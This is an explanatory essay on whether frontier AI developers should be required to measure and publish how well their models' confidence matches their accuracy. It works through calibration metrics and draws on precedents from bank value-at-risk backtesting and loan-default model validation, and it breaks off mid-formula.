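# Should frontier AI developers be required to validate and disclose how well their models' confidence matches their accuracy?

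## What calibration is, and what a duty to validate and disclose it could mean

A predictive model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, and rain falls on about thirty of them, its 30% forecasts are calibrated. The same test applies to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident, and people who rely on its confidence will check too few of its answers.

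Some companies train the most capable general-purpose models, and the usual name for them is frontier developers. Whether the law should make them test for calibration and publish the results depends a good deal on what a calibration figure measures and what it leaves out. (In finance the word has a second use: to calibrate a model often means to set its parameters so that it fits observed data. That sense plays no part in the question.)

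### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the definition formally. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p between 0 and 1,

```
P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p
```

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. One wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, since about one in ten such answers should be wrong. Guo and colleagues write that no real system is perfectly calibrated, and that no finite test could compute calibration exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a sample holds few answers at each value. Testers instead group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

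Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and it can be high or low in a calibrated model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check, because it is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

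That model lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones by their confidence. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, adding ten points to every confidence would not change the AUROC, though a model that had been well calibrated would now be overconfident. The ranking is enough for someone who has time to check a hundred answers out of a thousand, but someone deciding whether a 5% risk of error is tolerable needs the confidence numbers themselves to be right.

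### Two scores and a worked example

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions to a model, asks for a confidence with each answer, and then marks the answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The model gets 745 answers right, an accuracy of 74.5%. The most common summary of its calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size:

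```
ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|
    = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10
    = 0.09
```

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. The model's confidence differs from its accuracy by nine percentage points on average. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so a model that understated its accuracy by the same amounts would also score 0.09.

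A reliability diagram preserves the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. It plots accuracy (vertical) against confidence (horizontal), and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The example gives three points, at (0.60, 0.55), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.85). All three fall below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident. Accuracy also rises with confidence, so the model has some discrimination (its AUROC is about 0.66, if ties count as half). The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents (the right-hand point represents half of them), so many published diagrams include a histogram.

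The example is simple because the model used only three confidence levels. When confidence can take any value, somebody has to choose how to group the values into "bins". *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one season of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins, and the three diagrams are drastically different. The paper proposes an algorithm that picks the bins automatically. ECE also depends on the bins, so a rule that required an ECE without fixing the method would let whoever calculated it influence the result.

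The other standard measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

```
Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²
```

A lower score is better. In the example, a correct answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, while a wrong answer at the same confidence adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The three groups contribute 50, 66 and 68.75, which gives a score of about 0.185. The 75 wrong answers at 95% confidence account for more than a third of the total.

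The Brier score comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by announcing whatever the scoring method rewarded instead of what they thought would happen. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. Statisticians now call this a proper scoring rule, meaning one that a forecaster optimizes, in expectation, by reporting its true belief. Under Brier's squared penalty, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.2725 for reporting 95%. In general, reporting q when the belief is p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty, so any exaggeration raises it. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do best to claim certainty, which would lower the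 expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30.

Brier also compared forecast with observed frequencies in 85 rain forecasts, and found that it rained after only half of those that gave an 80% to 100% chance of rain. His version of the score adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score for a yes-or-no outcome. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

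ECE is not a proper scoring rule. If the model in the example had reported 74.5% on every question, its ECE would have been zero, which a developer could exploit. Its Brier score would have worsened slightly, from 0.185 to 0.190, because a constant forecast has no discrimination.

The price of this protection is that the Brier score measures several things at once. *Calibration in Context* (2026) sets out the standard way to take it apart:

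```
Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty
0.1848      = 0.0085         − 0.0137         + 0.1900
```

The second line gives the figures for the example. Uncertainty is the score of the constant 74.5% forecast, and it depends only on how many answers were right. Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if the model's stated confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% became 55%, 70% and 85%, the accuracies it achieved. That would lower the score to about 0.176 without changing any answer or how the answers rank by confidence. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that weather forecasters have split the score this way for decades, while machine-learning practitioners routinely report only the total.

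The total can mislead badly. Someone who guesses at random among four options, and gives 25% confidence each time, gets a Brier score of 0.1875. The model in the example is right three times as often but gets 0.185, which is barely better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the random guesser as the baseline for a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five of the models did worse than the baseline, several of them despite reasonable accuracy, which is good evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee usable confidence. The evidence is weaker for the benchmark's headline contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model at 82.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the best calibrated. Both have a Brier score of 0.103, and that score rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

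### Where a language model's confidence comes from

All of these calculations need a confidence for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is correct. For a weather service, the confidence is the forecast. For a language model, at least three quantities could serve as the confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that evaluators should always specify which one they are testing.

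One measure of a model's confidence is the set of probabilities it assigns to tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the largest as the model's confidence. This works less well with free text, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and a low probability may only mean that the wording was unusual.

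Another signal is the confidence stated in the model's answer, as in "I am 80% sure". A tester can ask any model for it on almost any task. But the stated number is itself generated text, and it changes with the phrasing of the request. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that models also seem to favor multiples of five.

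The remaining signal is the model's behavior. A model may hedge ("it was probably 1974") or abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. People notice these cues without being told to. But scoring a hedge requires turning it into a number, and readers differ over which number, so a hedge's calibration depends partly on who reads it. Terranova and colleagues asked speakers of seven languages what range of probability various hedged answers conveyed. The average range was between 22 and 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages did.

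The signals often disagree. In 23 variants of openly available models, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions and stated numbers the worst. Prompting the models to hedge raised the average ECE of the token probabilities from 0.11 to 0.28. On open questions, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, but both were very poor, with ECEs of 0.49 and 0.54. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier systems.

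*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gap in four models, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. The comparison favors the token probabilities because the researchers had first adjusted them to fit observed accuracy. Even so, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, beyond what the token probabilities predicted, so it seems to carry some information of its own. It is less clear whether models act on that information sensibly. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models may fail to decline questions when their stated confidence is low.

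Chatbot users normally see only the model's text, so they have access only to its stated confidence and its behavior. Programmers who use a model through its developer's programming interface can sometimes get token probabilities too, but not for many leading models. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove requests for token probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. Anthropic offers a service that lets programs written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. According to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty in its replies.

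Google, by contrast, announced token probabilities for Gemini models on its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). A developer has since reported on Google's forum that two newer models no longer return them (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), though one forum post is weak evidence of a policy. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing language models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return the probabilities. Whether OpenAI returns them can depend on the model and its settings, according to its guide.

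Outsiders who can't see a model's token probabilities can partly work around this by asking the same question ten times and treating the share of matching answers as the confidence, at ten times the cost. Otherwise they have to work with what the model writes. For many models, therefore, only the developer could fulfill a duty to report the calibration of token probabilities, and the figure would describe something most users never see. Stated confidence and abstention are closer to what people rely on, and an outside tester can check them without the developer's help.

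### Four possible duties

"A duty to validate and disclose calibration" sounds like a single obligation, but it bundles several that a legislature could adopt separately.

The least demanding duty is to measure calibration. The developer would have to test its model on the 1,000 questions and calculate the results, but could keep them private. A duty of independent checking would bring in experts who did not build the model and have the authority to force changes. They would ask who chose the questions, which confidence signal the test used, how the developer drew the bins and who marked the answers. A duty to publish would let customers and researchers read the results, most likely in the system card, the report on testing that a developer releases with a new model. Finally, the law could set a minimum standard. If the limit were an ECE of 0.05 on a specified test, the model in the example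 would fail with its ECE of 0.09, and its developer would have to fix it or keep it off the market.

A regulator could require some of these without the rest. It could demand measurement and an independent check but keep the results confidential. It could also demand publication without a check, in which case readers would have to trust the company's figures.

Bank supervisors use "validation" to mean checking that a model performs as intended and finding its limits, both before and during use. A duty on frontier developers to validate and disclose calibration would therefore cover measurement, independent checking and publication. A minimum standard would be a further step and needs its own argument, because somebody would have to decide how much miscalibration is too much in a product that both drafts wedding speeches and answers questions about drug doses. Publication leaves that judgment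 to the people who use the model, including the companies (deployers) that build it into their own products and know what they want it for.

Finance offers obvious precedents because its regulators have decades of experience with rules for probabilistic models. Banks estimate the chance of a large trading loss or of a borrower's default, and rating agencies grade the risk that a bond will not be repaid. In each case, regulators have had to settle who tests the forecasts, who sees the results and what happens after a bad record. For instance, a bank whose trading losses exceed its model's predictions too often has to hold more capital. The comparison is loose in one respect, because somebody has to choose the questions for a language model and decide which of its answers count as right, whereas a borrower repays or defaults whatever anyone thinks of the bank's model.

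## Trading-risk models: backtests that raise a bank's capital requirement

Large banks trade bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, and one of them can lose hundreds of millions of dollars on a bad day. Supervisors require them to cover this risk with capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The right amount depends on how risky the bank's positions are. The bank knows much more about that than its supervisor does, but it has a reason to understate the risk because capital is expensive.

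In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors whose standards national regulators write into their own rules, allowed banks to calculate their trading capital with their own models. A bank that did so had to backtest its model, comparing past predictions with what then happened, and hold more capital if the model did badly. Many banks already ran such comparisons for their own purposes. In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the committee conceded that no test of this kind could catch every bad model without raising false alarms about many good ones, but still preferred it to "a purely judgmental standard or one with no incentive features whatsoever". American banks could use their own models from 1998, according to *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*.

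### One prediction a day

Backtests check a bank's value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that its trading portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability. The Basel test uses a probability of 1% and a horizon of one day. If a bank reports a VaR of $50 million on Monday evening, it is predicting a 99% chance that it won't lose more than that on Tuesday. A $60 million loss on Tuesday would count as an exception, but a $49 million loss or a gain would not. The backtest therefore checks calibration at a single confidence level, 99%.

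The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which contains the current rule, defines the day's result in two ways. The actual result includes the day's trading. The hypothetical result takes the positions the bank held the previous evening and revalues them at the new day's prices. The hypothetical result is the fairer test of the model, since the VaR applied to those positions, but the actual result can show that the bank's trading is more volatile than its model implies. Both exclude fees and commissions, which would otherwise cushion losses. The bank counts exceptions on each version, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out the figures for a bad day.

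The supervisor takes the count for the latest 250 trading days, about a year, and looks up the consequence in a table. The last column below comes from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which sets out the statistics behind the rule.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
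| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 100% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% |

A bank in the red zone has to hold a third more capital than it would for the same portfolio and model in the green zone. The increase was also a third under the 1996 rules, when the multiplier ran from 3 to 4. Those rules applied the multiplier to VaR, but the framework now applies it to expected shortfall, the average loss on days worse than a chosen threshold. The backtest still uses VaR, so the penalty now depends on a test of a prediction closely related to the one that sets the capital.

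### How much 250 days can reveal

Suppose the VaR is accurate and each day's result is independent of the others. The number of exceptions then follows the binomial distribution:

```
P(k exceptions) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)
```

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The expected number of exceptions is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5. The formula gives an 8.1% chance of none, 20.5% of one, 25.7% of two, 21.5% of three and 13.4% of four. These add up to 89.2%, leaving 10.8% for five or more, which matches the Committee's table. About one accurate model in nine will leave the green zone in a given year by chance. Over ten separate years, a bank with an accurate model has a 1 − 0.892¹⁰, or about 68%, chance of leaving it at least once.

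If the VaR is too low and losses exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%, its true coverage is 98%, and the model will average five exceptions a year, twice as many as it should. With 0.02 and 0.98 in the formula, the chances of zero to four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. These add up to a 43.9% chance of being in the green zone, again as in the Committee's table. The chance of being in the red zone is only 3%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, this model understates VaR by about 12%. A model with 97% coverage understates it by about 19% and still falls in the green zone 12.8% of the time.

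Moving the cutoff reduces one error only by increasing the other. If supervisors rejected models at seven exceptions, they would wrongly reject 1.4% of accurate models but accept 76.4% of those with 98% coverage. More data would reduce both errors. With 1,000 days, the Committee's method would start the amber zone at 15 exceptions, which would wrongly flag an accurate model about 8% of the time and miss a model with 98% coverage about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank may have changed both its portfolio and its model.

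### How the amber zone handles doubtful results

No single cutoff keeps both error rates low, so the Basel Committee chose three zones. The amber zone starts at the number of exceptions where an accurate model's chance of having that many or fewer reaches 95%, and the red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. A result in the amber zone is weak evidence that a model is inaccurate. For example, exactly five exceptions are only 2.6 times as likely from a model with 98% coverage as from an accurate one.

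The first penalty is correspondingly mild. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution VaR would have to rise by about 13% to restore 99% coverage. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 is also an increase of about 13%. The Committee also considered that real markets produce more extreme losses than a normal distribution predicts, which is a reason for larger steps.

Under the 1996 document, the multiplier would go up in this zone (then yellow) unless the bank could demonstrate that its model was sound, for example by showing results for separate parts of its trading business. If an exception occurred because the bank had recorded an overseas office's positions incorrectly, or because its software divided by the wrong number, the increase should apply. If it occurred because markets had suddenly become volatile in a way that nearly all models would miss, the supervisor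 could be lenient, since the Basel Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". Under the current text, which is firmer, supervisors are to impose a higher requirement in the amber zone, though the exception count only "generally" determines its size. Banks must still document and explain every exception.

In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model. The 1996 document allowed one excuse, a major shift in market behavior that causes many exceptions at once, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

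### Tests for single trading desks

A bank's model can pass for the bank as a whole but work badly for one of its trading desks, the units that each handle a particular set of positions. The current framework therefore tests every desk for which a bank wants to use its own model. A desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year against a 99% VaR, or more than 30 against a 97.5% VaR. These limits are loose, since an accurate model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions. According to the Committee's binomial table, a desk whose 99% VaR covered only 95% of days would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time, though it might exceed the other limit. If a desk fails, the bank has to calculate that desk's capital by the standardized approach, a formula that regulators write, which is a harsher consequence than a multiplier.

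The profit-and-loss attribution test can detect flaws that counting exceptions misses, since a model can produce the right number of exceptions even if it omits some of the desk's risks and exaggerates others. The test compares two figures for how much the desk's end-of-day positions gained or lost by the end of the next day. One is the hypothetical result, which uses the prices and methods behind the bank's reported profits. The other comes from the risk model, which uses only the market factors its builders included. If they left out an important one, the two figures will diverge.

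The bank compares the figures over 250 days in two ways. It ranks the days from worst to best on each series and calculates the correlation between the rankings (Spearman's correlation). It also finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). For example, if losses of more than $1 million made up 10% of the hypothetical results and 20% of the model's results, the gap at that point would be 0.10. A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the largest gap is below 0.09, and in the red zone if the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest gap is above 0.12. A desk in the red zone has to use the regulators' formula until it returns to green and meets the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. The whole bank can lose the right to use its own models if the desks that pass account for less than 10% of its capital requirement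 for trading risk.

### Too few exceptions in calm markets

Early backtests turned up too few exceptions, even though banks have a reason to understate their risk, which would produce too many. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined daily data from six large American banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceptions in 3,640 daily forecasts, while accurate models would have produced about 36.

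Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The exception rate was 3.6% across the 385 forecasts for those months, with only two exceptions in the remaining 3,255 forecasts. The banks' VaRs were much too high in calm markets and too low in the crisis. Some losses also went far beyond VaR, which an exception count doesn't record. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models, which tracked thousands of market prices, with a simple statistical model that used only each bank's past profits and losses and raised its forecast after turbulent days. The simple model did at least as well. It had 43 exceptions, much closer to the expected number, and its VaRs were generally lower.

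Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, took daily figures for 1999 to 2005 from the annual reports of Canada's six largest commercial banks. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, where accurate models would have produced 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%.

Part of the explanation is that banks' reported trading results then included fees, which are nearly always positive, while their VaRs ignored them. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%, although the rates of the three most cautious banks hardly changed. Some banks also added up the VaRs of separate businesses as if all of them would have their worst day together, which regulation required of banks that built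 their total from separate VaRs. These practices could make good models look cautious. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models against results that included fees and trading during the day, and that this could also lead supervisors to accept a faulty model. The current definitions of the daily result address much of this problem.

The backtest may also have encouraged caution, because it penalizes a bank for too many exceptions but never for too few. Berkowitz and O'Brien raise this possibility, and Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, lists the supervisor's asymmetric penalties as a separate cause. But a rough calculation shows that the multipliers alone can't be the reason. Suppose a bank's requirement is the multiplier times its VaR, and its results follow a normal distribution. If its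 accurate VaR is $100 million and it reports that figure, its expected requirement is about $153 million, including increases caused by false alarms. If it reports $71 million instead, losses will exceed the reported VaR on 5% of days and the bank will probably end up in the red zone, but its expected requirement is only about $140 million because the multiplier stops at 2.00.

The table of multipliers is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a bank that cared only about the multiplier would understate its risk. Presumably banks hold back because the amber zone brings scrutiny and they could lose permission to use the model.

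### Too many exceptions in 2008

A long-run average can make a risk model look well calibrated even if the model failed in a crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' forecasts were so cautious that there were almost no exceptions. After that, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, one on 5% and one on 10%. A 10% rate is equivalent to 25 exceptions in 250 days, and the red zone starts at 10. Over the whole period, however, the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, because the years with too few exceptions offset the years with too many.

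One cause was that the models reacted slowly. On average they used about three years of market history, and the latest data took about a month to reach them. Regulation added to the delay by requiring at least a year of history. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) argues that banks also understated their risk on purpose when capital was scarce. The paper uses 497 quarterly observations on 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

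Begley and colleagues then measured each bank's equity relative to its assets at the start of a quarter. A bank with little equity might take more or less risk than usual, but if it reports its VaR honestly, losses should still exceed that figure on 1% of days. When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all of them in the same quarter. Under simplifying assumptions, it implies that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

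Another possible explanation is that some banks had bad models, which first cost them equity and then kept failing. Begley and colleagues tested this using the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four or more exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it had less reason to avoid further exceptions. Banks in this position averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer, and the link with low equity was also stronger among them. The researchers argue, reasonably, that model quality wouldn't change abruptly at that boundary, but the yellow group had only 24 observations, compared with 392 in the green. The pattern is consistent with banks having deliberately understated their risk, but it doesn't rule out bad models that kept failing.

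Banks can influence their VaR because they choose how to simulate market movements and how much history to use. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that JPMorgan restated a VaR using the previous year's method after a large trading loss in 2012. A low VaR reduces the capital requirement immediately, while the higher multiplier comes later, if at all, so a bank that urgently needs capital may find it worthwhile to understate its VaR.

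### Why supervisors suspended the penalty in March 2020

Exceptions rose sharply again when markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, count 57 exceptions at nine of the largest American banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 per bank and about ten times the expected number. The multipliers would have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion while the banks were taking losses and markets depended on them to keep trading.

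Supervisors responded within weeks. American regulators let certain banks keep their multiplier from December 31, 2019, according to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). Later they excluded all exceptions that occurred from March 6 to March 27. In Britain, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the increase by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models left out. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2020) lowered a separate part of the multiplier, which supervisors set at their discretion.

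Banks had a case for leniency. The binomial table assumes that each day is independent, but a single shock can cause exceptions on many days, and ten exceptions with one cause are weaker evidence about a model than ten with separate causes. To test whether better models would have had fewer exceptions, Abboud and colleagues applied several standard models to a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Even the best had six exceptions in the quarter, and others had between nine and eleven. They concluded that market conditions were the main cause.

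This defense of the regulators' decision comes from the Federal Reserve's own staff, and the comparison makes the banks' models look somewhat better than they were. As Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, banks tend to set their VaRs high, which may have kept the number of exceptions down. Evidence also suggests that the models missed information they could have used. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that exceptions at a trading desk in the previous ten business days helped to predict new ones, especially during the pandemic. An accurate forecast would already have taken those earlier losses into account. So the models probably did have a fault, though supervisors had good reasons not to punish it then. But banks may now expect the same relief in the next crisis, when the temptation to understate risk is greatest.

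### What makes this backtest possible

The Basel rule gives banks a lot of freedom in how they build their models, but for the test of the whole bank, every model must predict a single loss figure for the next day at 99% confidence. A bank can't switch to an easier prediction after a bad quarter. The outcome is known a day later and depends mostly on market prices that the bank doesn't control, although Berkowitz and O'Brien note that banks have some discretion over when they report gains and losses on assets that rarely trade. The capital increase for a fifth or a tenth exception is also public before the year begins. A supervisor may still waive the increase, as happened in 2020, but has to depart from a published rule to do so.

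A frontier developer can mark thousands of a model's answers in a day, whereas a bank gets one result per trading day, so a calibration test could have much lower error rates than the Basel backtest. The backtest's single defined prediction is harder to copy, because a language model may be 99% confident about a date, a diagnosis or a line of code and be right at a different rate for each. To make a calibration test as hard to renegotiate as the VaR backtest, a regulator would have to set the questions, the measure of confidence and the consequence of a bad score before the developer saw any results.

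## Loan-default models: validating probabilities when outcomes are rare and slow

A bank learns within a day whether its losses have exceeded its VaR, but it has to wait a year to check its forecast of that year's defaults on company loans, and few borrowers default in most years. Regulators still let large banks calculate capital from their own default forecasts. Basel II, a revision of the international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, introduced this option. Under the older method, a bank held the same capital against nearly every unsecured company loan, which gave it a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. Basing capital on forecasts could remove that reason, but only if the forecasts were accurate. The Basel Committee's *Update on work of the Accord Implementation Group related to validation* (2005) described validating the systems that produce these forecasts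 as one of the greatest challenges of Basel II.

### From a borrower's grade to a capital requirement

The main forecast is the probability of default (PD), the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. For a corporate borrower, the bank's model starts with figures from the company's accounts, such as debt, profit and sales growth. It may also use judgments about the company's managers or competitive position, and a loan officer can override the result. The bank then groups borrowers of similar risk into grades and gives each grade a single PD. Under EU rules, that PD reflects the grade's average default rate over a mix of good and bad years.

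The PD enters the capital formula twice:

```
capital per euro lent = LGD × (bad-year default rate − PD) × maturity adjustment

bad-year default rate = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) )
```

LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second line comes from a one-factor model by the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, in which a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls too low. That value depends partly on the borrower's own circumstances and partly on a factor that all borrowers share, roughly the state of the economy. The asset correlation, ρ, measures how strongly asset values depend on the shared factor. The second line gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse.

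For a company with a PD of 1%, ρ is about 0.19 under the rules, and the bad-year default rate is 14%. The formula subtracts the 1% that the bank expects and should cover from interest and provisions. If the LGD is 45% and the loan has two and a half years to run, the bank needs capital of about 7.4% of the loan. With a PD of 0.5% it would need 5.6%, so halving the PD saves about a quarter of the capital. Halving the PD saves a larger proportion for safer borrowers, about a third if it falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

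### What a bank has to check each year

EU law requires banks to compare estimated default probabilities with realized default rates for each grade. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects them to do this every year and to investigate any result that breaches a set threshold. It also expects a full validation of every important model at least once every three years.

Banks test calibration separately from discrimination, which is how well a model's grades distinguish defaulters from other borrowers. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) use the AUROC to measure discrimination. The bank compares this year's AUROC with the one from the model's initial validation and divides any fall by its standard error. A model that halved every borrower's probability of default would pass this test because the ranking of borrowers would stay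 the same, so only the calibration test could detect the error.

Banks must also add a margin of conservatism to each PD to cover likely errors in the estimate. The fewer borrowers a grade has and the shorter its history, the larger the margin should be. A bank with poor data must therefore hold more capital, which gives it a good reason to collect better data. When a bank with thin data has drawn on outside default records, the ECB does not let it conclude that the PD and its own long-run default rate have no material difference solely because a test finds no statistically significant one.

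The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require the large banks it supervises directly to send it validation results for all their approved models. The bank's validators also give each model an overall rating on a four-step scale. The 2019 instructions define this scale by the effect on risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total used to calculate the capital requirement. An error that could change this total by 10% or more counts as a severe deficiency.

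### The Jeffreys test, step by step

For calibration, the 2019 instructions use a test named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys:

1. At the start of the year, the bank takes the borrowers in a grade who are not in default and notes their number, N, and the PD it applies to them. It leaves out borrowers with outdated ratings.
2. At the end of the year, it counts the borrowers who have defaulted, D. A borrower who defaults twice counts once, and one whom the bank has moved to another model in the meantime still counts.
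3. It takes a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. This distribution shows how plausible each possible value of the true default probability is after the year's result. The halves come from the Jeffreys prior, a starting assumption that adds very little information of its own.
4. It calculates how much of the distribution lies at or below the PD. This is the p-value, and a low one means that the true default probability is very likely higher than the PD.

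The bank repeats the calculation for every grade and for the whole portfolio, and reports the p-values. For example, in a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers with a 1% probability of default, the bank expects ten defaults.

| Defaults in the year | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.002 |

At the conventional 5% significance level, 16 defaults are enough to reject the estimated probability of default (PD). But a bank that tests 20 grades should expect about one to fail this test by chance, even if every PD is accurate.

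The test is one-sided, so a bank that sets all its PDs at twice the true figure will almost always pass, much as a bank with an inflated VaR stays in the green zone. The test also uses the final PD, after the bank has added its margin of conservatism and applied any regulatory minimum. A pass therefore means that the PD is probably not too low, which is what supervisors care about most, but it doesn't show that the PD is calibrated.

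### Why defaults that come together weaken the test

The threshold of 16 assumes that defaults are independent, as if each borrower drew its own lottery ticket. In a recession many companies fail for the same reason. The Vasicek model can show how much this matters. For an asset correlation of 0.12, the lowest that the capital formula uses for large companies, the default rate that an accurate PD of 1% should exceed in only one year in 20 is:

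```
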